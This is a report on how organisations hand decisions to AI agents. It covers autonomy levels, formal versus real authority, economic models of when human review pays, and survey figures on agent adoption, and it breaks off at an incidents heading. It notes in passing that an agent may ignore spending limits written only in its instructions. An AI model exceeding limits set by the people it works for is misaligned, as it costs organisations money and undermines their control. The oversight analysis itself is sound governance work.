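# Delegation of authority to AI agents: how fast it is spreading and what could slow it

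## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An organisation delegates authority to AI agents when its people hand work, and sometimes the right to make decisions about that work, to AI systems that can act. A bank might use an agent to sort complaints, a software firm to change its code, and a shop to refund customers. Many of today's agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A chatbot only produces an answer, but an agent can also send the email or make the payment, so somebody has to decide beforehand what it may do without asking.

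Much of the vocabulary for describing an AI agent's authority existed before AI agents did. Economists worked out what it means to leave a decision to a subordinate by studying managers, boards and shareholders. Engineers drew up scales of automation for remotely controlled machines. Both sets of ideas apply fairly well to AI agents.

### What counts as an agent

"AI agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to the 1970s and point out that even the leading AI companies emphasise different things. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently" within guardrails that people set. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's AI site, uses "AI agent" for a single system that acts with some autonomy and "agentic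 AI" for several coordinated agents that work for long periods with little supervision.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent more plainly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition usefully leaves out independence, because defining an agent as something that decides independently would partly assume the answer to how much independence companies give their agents.

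An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived broken, the language model processes the message along with its standing instructions and produces a request to look up the order. Ordinary software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model. The model compares the order with the shop's refund policy and may then call another tool that pays out the money. Such products exist. DeepL, a translation company, describes an agent that finds a customer's subscription, checks it against internal policy and calculates the refund in the billing system. A team can set it to pause for human approval before it goes further.

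By autumn 2026 AI systems could do much harder work than comparing an order with a page of rules. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) lists current systems' uses in research, which include retrieving literature, writing and debugging code, analysing data, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, operating tools and helping to draft reports. Some systems combine several of these activities across a large part of a project. In AutoResearchClaw, agents can move a study from stage to stage by themselves, but a researcher decides at set checkpoints whether it continues. In the Virtual Lab, a person chooses the goal and one agent directs the discussions of a group of other agents. If a shop limits its refund agent's authority, the reason is probably doubt about how often the agent errs or who answers for the errors, and seldom that the agent cannot carry out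 the steps.

### Using AI, delegating a task, delegating a decision

A clerk who asks a chatbot to soften the tone of an apology is using AI without giving it any authority. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) makes the same point about firms, which can use AI tools without delegating any economically meaningful action to them.

Task delegation starts when the clerk gives the agent work to carry out, regardless of who approves the result. The agent might look up the order, check the policy and fill in the refund form. Delegating a decision right goes further, because it lets the agent settle a question for the organisation, in this case whether the customer gets the money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, and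 so raises the question of who is accountable. In practice, companies can divide up the work but leave authority, responsibility and accountability vague. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a "critic" agent in a team of research agents, which may find a flaw in the work but have no authority to stop it.

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), a paper on corporations, divides a decision into four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. For a refund, these are filling in the form, approving it, paying the customer, and checking the month's refunds afterwards. A shop can give an agent the form and the payment but keep the approval and the checking. The agent then does much of the work, while the shop still makes the decision. Fama and Jensen argued that when decision-makers do not bear the financial results, organisations tend to separate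 initiation and implementation from ratification and monitoring, to protect those who do bear them. An AI agent loses nothing when it pays the wrong customer, so by this reasoning we would expect companies to hand over the work before the approval.

Autonomy is also distinct from delegated decision authority, and *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, warns against equating the two. The first version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, separates the range of actions open to an agent from its freedom to choose when and how to act. For example, one refund agent might follow a rigid script and pay every claim under $100 that meets four conditions. Another might plan its own investigation, choose which records to search and write up its findings, but have no payment tool. The second agent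 has far more autonomy, but only the first can settle a claim.

### The steps by which authority grows

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operating undersea machines. Five steps are enough for an organisation handing over decisions. The table follows two refund requests at a shop, one for $60 and one for $400. Once the shop lets its agent pay refunds by itself, it limits the agent to $100 per refund.

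| Step | The $60 request | The $400 request | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent advises | The clerk decides and pays, with the agent's summary to hand | The same | The clerk |
| 2. It proposes and a person approves | The agent fills in the refund; no money moves until the clerk approves | The same | The clerk |
| 3. It acts while a person watches | The agent pays; the clerk follows on a screen and can stop a payment | Goes to the clerk | The agent up to $100, unless the clerk steps in |
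| 4. It acts alone within limits | The agent pays; a supervisor checks a sample each week | Goes to the clerk | The agent up to $100, the clerk above it |
| 5. It acts without routine review | The agent pays | The agent pays; the shop has lifted the limit and looks only after a complaint or an alarm | The agent |

The shop hands over most of the work between the first and second steps. It begins to hand over the right to decide at the third, where refunds go through unless the clerk objects. A distracted clerk therefore lets through refunds that would have been held up at the second step. Watching an agent is also hard, and Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over.

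The spending limit matters most at the fourth step, where it serves as approval in advance. A manager approves a whole class of refunds at once, and the agent passes any refund outside the limit to a person. Escalating such cases is common advice. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI tells builders to have agents escalate high-risk decisions such as large refunds, and IMDA gives payments above a preset amount as an example of where a person should approve. The limit has to be built into the payment software, which can block a payment whatever the model produces, because the model may not follow a limit written only in its instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of AI risk, makes the general point that written restrictions work only when procedures and technical controls enforce them. The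 shop also needs a limit per customer, since a limit per refund would still let the agent give one customer five refunds of $80, or $400 in total.

By the fifth step the shop no longer checks the work afterwards, which was its last routine part in the process. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a more extreme end point, where the user can only read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper defines five levels by the user's role while the agent works: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The "approver" label can be confusing, because the agent contacts the approver only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action, so that level is closer to the fourth step here than to the second.

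A company doesn't have to give an agent more authority because the agent has improved. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unsupervised on a simple job. Zheng and colleagues stress that authority attaches to particular actions rather than to the agent as a whole, so the same refund agent might issue a $60 refund on its own, propose cancelling a subscription, and only advise on whether to close the account of a customer it has flagged for fraud. Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter control over actions that are harder to reverse, so sending an email to a customer or making a financial trade needs tighter control than drafting an email.

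### Formal and real authority

The table records who has the right to decide, but someone else may actually control the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and actual control real authority. In companies, different people routinely hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives in turn often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up. This happens because the people with formal authority often have less information. A manager who knows much less about a case than her subordinate has the right to overrule him, but she has little reason to, since her own choice could easily be worse.

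If the refund agent is on the second step and sends all its proposals to one manager, and 600 arrive in an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds for each. That is barely enough time to open the order, read the correspondence and look at the photograph of the headphones. She has noticed that the agent is usually right, so she keeps approving its proposals. Her formal authority still matters, because she can refuse any refund and perhaps take the job away from the agent tomorrow, but in practice the agent chooses which refunds customers receive.

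In Aghion and Tirole's account, signing is sensible for a manager who is badly informed, as an overloaded one will be, provided her aims and her subordinate's do not differ too much. Telling her to concentrate harder is therefore unlikely to change much. According to Zheng and colleagues, her approval counts only if she can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the proposal or pass it upwards. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming a formality, and the company may hold her responsible for outcomes she could not in practice control. Having the agent attach its reasons or a confidence score is not a dependable remedy either, because such information has not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

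Real authority can shift to the agent even on the first step, where it has no formal power. Suppose its summary offers the clerk two options, a full refund or store credit, and leaves out a replacement. The clerk still makes the decision, but the agent has chosen her options. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to this situation, arguing that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the final approval. Park also compared a Llama model from Meta before and after the training that vendors use to steer a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave good grounds for it, so some of the control may lie with the vendor. Park's scenarios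 concerned high-stakes business decisions, and it is unclear how much of this applies to a decision about a pair of headphones.

The gap can also exist before a company deploys an agent. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical consumer-goods company that wants an agent to pre-approve discounts. The software's list of roles shows who may authorise a discount, but the staff rely on somebody else, who has no formal authority in the system. An agent built from the list would follow the documented process, which the company does not really use, and would have no way to recognise the person whose judgement the company depends on.

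### Breadth, depth and latitude

Delegation to AI agents can grow in at least three ways, each of which may proceed at a different rate. Breadth is the share of organisations that use agents. Depth is the share of their work that agents do. Latitude is how much agents may do without human approval.

If ten of a hundred shops have refund agents on the second step, and a year later forty do, all still on the second step, breadth has quadrupled and latitude has not changed. If one shop's agent goes from preparing one refund in twenty to preparing sixteen in twenty, with a clerk approving every one, depth has risen sixteenfold, again with no change in latitude. If another shop's agent already handles every request and the shop raises its spending limit from $50 to $500, latitude has increased greatly, but a survey that covered only whether shops use AI agents would show no change.

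The quantities can even seem to move in opposite directions. Suppose ten shops each let their agents give refunds of up to $100, so the average limit is $100. If all ten raise their limit to $200 while thirty more shops start using agents with a limit of $0, the average falls to $50, even though no shop has lowered its limit.

Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, has more than doubled since late 2025. This measures breadth, using projects as a proxy for organisations. Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which hints at depth, though hours spent with a tool don't measure the share of work it does. Neither figure measures latitude, or what the agents may do unasked. The company's autonomy study concluded that people grant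 agents less latitude in practice than the models can handle. Latitude is also harder to observe from outside than breadth or depth, because it depends on permission settings, payment limits and managers' habits. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that there are not yet comparable worldwide data on which tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it.

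## Economic models of when to let an agent decide

A company that could give an agent more latitude still has to work out whether it would benefit. Economists have long studied this choice with human subordinates, and several papers in 2026 adapted the analysis to AI.

### What a boss gains and gives up

Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished formal from real authority, also described a trade-off in delegating authority. A subordinate who makes the final decision has more reason to look for good options, because nobody will overrule him, but his boss loses the power to stop choices she dislikes.

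Suppose a manager and her buyer both look for a new supplier. Her favourite would be worth $100 to her, and his $80. She finds hers half the time, and he finds his 40% of the time. If she decides, she uses her own supplier when she has one and his otherwise, and averages $66. If he decides, he does the reverse, and she averages $62, or $4 less, if he searches no harder. But if being able to decide makes him search hard enough to find a supplier 70% of the time, she averages $71 and does better by delegating.

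Letting an employee decide can motivate them to search harder for good options, but an AI agent runs the same search whether or not a manager can overrule it. The case for letting the agent decide therefore has to rest on other benefits, mainly saving the manager's time and speeding up the decision.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, studied a manager who knows less than her employee. In Park's summary, delegation is efficient only if the two want similar enough things. For example, the right goodwill payment to an angry customer might be anything from $0 to $120. A manager who knows nothing about the case guesses $60 and is wrong by $30 on average. Her employee knows the right figure but always pays $10 too much, so she does better by letting him decide. She could ask him for the figure and set the payment herself, but if he expects her to reduce it, he has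 a reason to inflate it, and she learns less.

A boss can usually narrow such a difference by changing the employee's bonus or watching him more closely. Park argues that a customer can only partly do this with a commercial AI model, because the vendor's training limits how far prompts and workflows can change its behavior. In Park's formal model, stronger defaults are harder to shift. Moving an AI that picks one option 99% of the time to an even split takes about three times as large a departure from its default, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, as moving one that picks it 90% of the time. The argument doesn't cover companies that run and train their own models. Software also has an advantage over an employee, because a company can test it on thousands of old cases before giving it any authority.

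### When a review pays for itself

If the point of delegating is to save the reviewer's time, an agent can be left to decide when reviewing its decisions costs more than the errors that review would prevent. Let *e* be the share of cases the agent gets wrong, *L* the loss from each error, *r* the cost of reviewing one case and *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches. Without review, errors cost an average of *e × L* per case. With review, the average cost per case is *r* plus *e × (1 − d) × L* for the errors the reviewer misses. Dropping review therefore saves money when *e × d × L* is less than *r*.

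The table assumes a $10 review that catches 80% of errors.

| Error rate | Loss per error | Cost per case without review | Cost per case with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $500 | $10 | $12 |
| 2% | $5,000 | $100 | $30 |
| 0.25% | $5,000 | $12.50 | $12.50 |

At a 2% error rate with $500 at stake, the review prevents $8 of losses on average and costs $10, so the company should drop it. With $5,000 at stake, it prevents $80 of losses and is worth keeping until the error rate falls below 0.25%. The break-even point at a 2% error rate is a loss of $625. An agent that is equally accurate on small and large payments should therefore make the final decision only on the small ones, which is the economic case for spending limits.

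The rule is hard to apply because cheaper reviews also tend to catch fewer errors. The manager with 600 refunds a day has 48 seconds for each, so if she earns $30 an hour, a review costs 40 cents. If the agent were wrong on 2% of $60 refunds and she caught 80% of those errors, each review would save an average of 96 cents. But at that pace she may catch only 30%, in which case a review saves 36 cents and isn't worth doing. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors real reviewers catch.

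The company also has to know the error rate. To be 95% sure that it is below 0.25%, the company would need to review about 1,200 cases in a row without finding an error, or about 1,500 if its reviewers catch only 80% of errors. Once it stops reviewing, it stops collecting this evidence, so it has a reason to keep checking a sample even when each check costs more than it saves.

The rule also works with averages, so it is a poor guide where one error could ruin the company. It leaves out delays, as well as good proposals that a reviewer wrongly rejects. And it treats errors as separate events, but an agent working from an outdated refund policy could repeat one mistake in hundreds of cases before anybody notices.

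### When reliability varies from task to task

An AI system may do one task very well and fail at another that looks almost identical, so a single error rate can obscure large differences between tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents tasks as points on a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is largest in the middle of a wide gap. Users may know the system's average performance, but they don't know where the gaps are.

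An average across gaps can mislead users, because wide gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. If the points are scattered at random, users encounter twice the error measured by a test that weights every gap equally. A company that relies on such a test may adopt a system that loses money on its employees' real work.

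Employees may then use the AI more than their employer would want. In an extension of the model, a worker can do a task himself, which takes effort, or pass it to the AI without checking the result. The employer wants him to pass it on only if the AI's work has a positive expected value, but the worker also counts the effort he saves. If the AI's answers to a certain kind of query lose the company $5 on average but save him effort worth $8 to him, he will pass those queries on. So the conflict of interest that Dessein studied can reappear between the company and its staff, even if the software has no interests.

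Gans also derives a condition for compulsory checking. A check must cost less than the expected loss it prevents, which closely resembles the review rule. By his baseline formula, a check is worth up to about a third of the value of a perfect answer when unchecked use would just break even, but only about a twentieth when the average error is half as large. If the system is very bad, the company does better not to use it at all. Gans concludes that human checks are most valuable when a system is almost good enough. However, he assumes that a check reveals exactly how reliable the AI is on the task at hand, and that the worker can then decline to use it.

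The model also allows for the opposite mistake. People who use an AI system only where they already trust it get no evidence about its other abilities. If a new version improves on tasks they have learned not to give it, they may never find out.

Gans's analysis is theoretical. He doesn't estimate how common over-delegation is, and he leaves out the contracts and monitoring an employer might use to curb it. His model does show that a worker's decision to delegate is only weak evidence that delegating is good for the company.

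### Adjusting authority with experience

A company that is unsure how reliable an agent is can start cautiously and adjust the agent's authority as results come in. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) models that authority as a weight between 0 and 1 on the AI's recommendation, with the remaining weight on a procedure the company has already validated. If the AI would put 60% of a fund into shares and the procedure would put in 40%, giving the AI a weight of one quarter puts 45% of the fund into shares.

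The method assigns probabilities to hidden conditions, such as the state of the market, and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. It then chooses the weight by balancing expected returns against several penalties. The most distinctive penalty, which Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, grows when the probabilities are spread out, when they have just changed abruptly and when the likely losses are large. The weight didn't change when Dixon varied only the AI's stated confidence, but it rose when the quality of the AI's evidence improved.

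In 500 simulated runs with an AI that broke down, the fund's worst fall from its peak averaged about 35% when it followed the AI alone and 12.5% when it used the adjustable weight. But when the simulated AI was excellent, this cautious method returned 6.1% a year, against 8.9% for following the AI outright.

Dixon compared the method with five simpler policies, and the method scored best in three of four scenarios. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that reduced its influence did slightly better. The scores measure the objective that the method is designed to maximise, so they are less impressive than they sound. On returns relative to risk, the method's average rank was the same as that of a policy based on the AI's stated confidence.

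The tests used simulated markets and historical market data with stored AI outputs, so the method has yet to run in a working organisation. Investment also suits the method unusually well, because a fund can give an AI's recommendation a quarter of the weight in a decision and see the result the next day. A bank, by contrast, must either grant or refuse a mortgage, and may wait years to learn whether it was right. For decisions like that, the useful part of the method is probably the principle that an AI's authority should rise and fall with its checked results.

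### Long jobs and chains of steps

Agents often do jobs with many steps, where small error rates compound. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

The 61% figure assumes that steps fail independently. If every failure instead came from the 1% of jobs in which a crucial document is missing, each step would still succeed 99% of the time, but so would the whole job. The success rate for real work presumably falls between 61% and 99%, and a company can't work out where from per-step reliability alone.

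Finding and repairing errors also raises the success rate. If a check after each step catches 80% of errors and the agent redoes the faulty step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.2%, and the 50-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. A person could instead check only the finished job and have the agent start again whenever it fails. With a perfect check, that takes 1.65 attempts on average. Both remedies assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which isn't true if the document is still missing. They also assume that a failed attempt does no harm, which may be true of a report the agent can rewrite but not of an email it has already sent.

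*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of automation on this arithmetic. In it, a chain is a run of consecutive steps that AI carries out, with a person checking only the last output. Adding a step to a chain saves a separate check but makes the chain less likely to succeed. The person has to prompt and check again after every failure, so the expected human time is the time for one check of the last step divided by the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

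They give an example with three steps, with time in arbitrary units.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total time of 35.4 units. But if AI does all three and the person checks only the final result, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The firm therefore gives AI the second step, even though AI fails at it 70% of the time. Doing that step by hand would break the chain, and the person would again have to spend about 25 units on the first step, which AI nearly always gets right.

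This is why gains grow when the steps AI can do are next to one another. In another of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If the two kinds alternate, the best plan uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24. Delegation can also increase in jumps, because AI may improve for some time without changing how a firm works, until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and several steps move to AI at once.

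Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in data on US occupations and business processes, combined with records of the tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than chance would predict, although the average run of consecutive AI steps was only 1.45 in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. In the occupational data, a step was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the step beside it was, after controlling for the type of occupation or activity. Business processes used less AI when the steps suited to it were scattered, but the occupational data showed no clear relationship. That may be because a language model had to supply the order of tasks for the occupations, while practitioners had recorded it for the processes. These findings are correlations, and they concern who does the work, not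 who has the right to decide.

The theory assumes that running the AI again costs nothing, and whether that holds depends on agent prices. It also assumes that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking its last step. More importantly, it assumes that the person catches every failure, so the loss per error, which drove the review rule, never enters the calculation. If the person in the three-step example instead missed 20% of bad results, about 37% of the work they accepted would be wrong, because the chain succeeds on only about 26% of attempts. The expected checking time would fall from 15.6 to about 10 because the person would accept something sooner, so a firm that tracked only the hours saved would see an improvement.

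## What organisations report in surveys

Most figures on how widely companies use AI agents, and on what they let agents decide, come from surveys of managers. Statistical offices and academic economists run a few surveys designed to represent firms in general, but these mostly ask about AI of any kind. The surveys that ask about agents come largely from consultancies and technology companies. This section starts with the more representative surveys because they show how much an adoption figure depends on how the question is worded and who answers it.

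### How many firms use AI at all

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks each to respond every 12 weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the share was 32%. By early May 2026, the unweighted share had risen to 19.8%, and it was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

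Firms that use AI tend to use it in a small part of the business. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of them used it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing. Two-thirds (66%) used AI solely to augment tasks, so at most about a third had used it to replace tasks or create new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. These answers cover the use of AI and, to some extent, task delegation, but not who approves the results. About 117,000 businesses responded, but they were only around a tenth of those approached.

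Surveys of executives produce much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms actively used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. In a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the US figure was 78%, weighted by employment. This is more than four times the Census Bureau's US figure of 18% from almost the same time.

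In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) thinks the most important reason for the gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures is probably the mix of firms. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees make up about 90% of the Census respondents but only 38% of the Atlanta Fed's, and small firms use AI less than the largest ones. Weighting by employment raises the Atlanta Fed figure further, from 69% to 78%.

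However, the mix of firm sizes seems to explain only a small part of the gap. The Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure is 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the questions asked, who answers them, or which firms of a given size reply.

A change in the Census Bureau's survey suggests that reported AI use depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions". Allen's growth figures imply that just under 10% of firms used AI in September 2025 under the old wording. By the end of the year, about 18% did under the new one. Some of the increase may be real growth, but the old measure had risen by only 3.9 points in the previous year, so new users are unlikely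 to account for all of the eight-point rise in three months.

The Atlanta Fed's question is broader still. It lists seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning, so executives may count systems that a small-business owner wouldn't think of as AI. The 78% falls to 54% if only text generation with large language models counts. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or may feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

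A firm can also count as a user without using AI much. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In a household survey that Allen cites, 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

### How far agents have spread

McKinsey's annual survey is one of the few that measure agent use over more than one year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. In mid-2026, 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

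The share of large organisations with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth came from organisations that had already been trying them out. The breadth of adoption therefore barely changed, while its depth probably increased.

The share of organisations scaling agents is far lower within any one function, between 3% and 12%, and is highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The overall figure is much higher because companies start in different functions. For example, consumer goods companies and retailers most often use agents in marketing and sales, while advanced manufacturers most often use them in supply chains and production. The sum of the figures for all eleven functions suggests that an organisation scaling agents does so in about three of them.

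These are percentages of people rather than organisations. The 1,719 respondents ranged from chief executives to staff with no managerial role, and each had to judge whether their employer had moved from piloting agents to scaling them. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP to adjust for differences in response rates, but the respondents are still volunteers rather than a random sample. The rise from 27% to 40% is more informative than either figure alone, since the same weaknesses presumably affected both years.

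Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) found that only 15% of respondents had scaled agents that work together across functions, and many of those used them in low-risk applications with low returns. Another 43% had deployed agents in more than one function, and 42% had tested or deployed them. The three figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be successive stages. All 501 respondents worked at US organisations that were already at least piloting agents, so the share of all US companies with coordinated multi-agent systems must be well below 15%.

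Surveys report higher adoption when they set a lower bar for it. Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies, surveyed 2,005 executives and found that 79% had agents in production (Mills, 2026, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*). That figure would include a company with one invoice-checking agent in one office. Only 20% used agents widely and consistently across several functions, according to StartupCafe's *79% dintre companii folosesc deja agenți AI în activitatea curentă*.

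### What organisations let agents decide

*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm EY, reports that 41% of surveyed organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. For example, 21% let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Many more (83%) used agents for lower-risk internal work, such as searching for and summarising documents.

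EY surveyed 1,754 senior executives and government officials with at least moderate responsibility for AI. All worked at organisations that already used agents and had annual revenue or a budget of at least $250 million, or $1 billion in larger markets. EY didn't weight the answers to match any wider population of companies. If about 73% of large organisations use agents in some form, as McKinsey's figures suggest, then 41% of users would be about 30% of all large organisations.

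The wording covers quite different arrangements. An agent that initiates a payment may only be filling in a form for somebody to approve. This is the first of Fama and Jensen's four steps and involves no decision right. An agent that signs and executes a contract does more, though a person may have settled the terms beforehand. An organisation counts towards the 41% whether its agents decide one kind of case or hundreds.

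In a survey of 1,333 senior leaders at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, the Indian IT services company Tata Consultancy Services found that only 10% of enterprises let agents execute decisions without human approval "across multiple functions or business areas" (TCS, 2026). The heading of its press release, "just 10% let AI act without human oversight", omits that qualification. The 10% excludes companies that let agents act without approval in only one department, so the share that allows it somewhere is probably higher.

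Avanade, an IT consultancy specialising in Microsoft products, commissioned a survey of 3,600 managers, also at companies with revenue above $500 million. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports the results for five kinds of AI. For each kind, 54% to 59% of managers said the systems their teams used could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The five kinds included chatbots, generative tools, predictive analytics and robotic process automation. The last of these is software that follows a fixed script to do tasks such as copying invoice data from one system to another, and companies ran such scripts unattended long before they had agents.

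That total also combines two very different levels of authority. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports that 19% of managers said generative AI completed defined processes from beginning to end without routine human approval. Another 29% said a person had to approve explicitly before it acted. About 35 points of the 54% for generative tools therefore probably come from systems that work within rules but don't finish a process alone.

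The highest figure came from the most loosely worded question. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey for the software company SAS in which nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers said agents played some decision-making role. An agent that only ranks job applications for a recruiter could count as having such a role.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
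|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | Senior leaders at companies with revenue of $500 million or more | Agents execute decisions without human approval in several functions or business areas | 10% |
| Avanade, in The Tribune | Managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Generative AI completes defined processes without routine approval | 19% |
| EY | Senior leaders at large organisations already using agents | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
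| Avanade, in Help Net Security | The same managers as in Avanade's other row | AI of a given kind acts within rules without routine review, or completes processes without approval | 54–59% |
| SAS, in Semafor | Decision-makers in 28 countries | Agents play some decision-making role | Nearly 90% |

One company could give survey answers that seem to conflict. An insurer might let an agent approve windscreen claims of up to $500, send every other claim to a person, and use agents in other departments only to write drafts. It would belong in EY's 41% if its managers consider those windscreen claims material, but not in TCS's 10%, because its agents decide in only one function. An old fraud model that automatically blocks suspicious payments could put it in Avanade's majority even if it had never bought an agent. The three headline figures are therefore compatible, and the finding that "most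 firms" let AI act alone doesn't mean that most have given up approving important decisions.

Sponsors' interests probably affect these surveys too, though it's hard to say in which direction. A consultancy can sell its services both to managers who fear they are falling behind and to managers who fear they have lost control. EY, which advises companies on connected controls, reported that companies with such controls were more likely to report savings, though it noted that this was only a correlation. Rackspace is a more obvious case. It sells managed computing services, and its *Only One-Third of Enterprises Realize Expected AI Value* (2026) found that 73% of respondents would pay extra for a fully managed AI service.

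Respondents also have reasons to exaggerate. In Avanade's survey, 75% of managers agreed that their company publicly overstates how advanced it is in AI, according to ap Verlag's *Deutsche Unternehmen überschätzen ihre KI-Reife*. These managers may be franker in an anonymous questionnaire, but the finding is a reason to treat self-reported progress with some suspicion.

### Human review on paper and in practice

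Even when surveys find that people still approve most decisions, the results can't show how much control those people have. In Genpact's survey, AI led or fully handled 40% of decision processes, more than twice the share of a year earlier, StartupCafe reports. Yet people still made or checked the decision in at least 87% of cases at each stage. Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations* describes an earlier Genpact survey of 545 executives, which found that nearly 80% of organisations ran agents in supervised modes, with people keeping final approval over most actions. Someone who investigates each case would give the same survey answer as someone who approves 600 proposals a day, like the refund manager.

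A few surveys asked about the quality of oversight and found weaknesses. EY found that 62% of organisations had capable human judgement covering most or all of their agents, but only 23% applied it consistently to every agent. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,500 IT professionals by the software company Ivanti. In that survey, 85% said every agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said this accountability held up in practice.

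Ivanti's respondents also reported that AI already acts alone quite often. About half said it autonomously adjusted performance settings (52%) or isolated risky devices (50%), and slightly fewer said it restarted services (47%) or applied patches and fixes (46%). But 55% said they would never rely on AI without human review in high-severity incidents. This is roughly what we would expect from the review rule, since restarting a service usually takes little effort and is easy to repeat if it fails, while a mistake during a major outage can be very expensive.

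Organisations may also be willing to delegate more than they currently do. EY's figures imply that about a third of respondents would trust agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with the 21% whose agents initiate transactions at all. It is unclear whether that gap is closing, because EY first ran its survey in 2026. Genpact's doubling is one of the few signs of a trend in decision-making, and the surveys have little data on how much latitude agents are given that is comparable to McKinsey's two years of data on agent use.

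### Incidents and near misses

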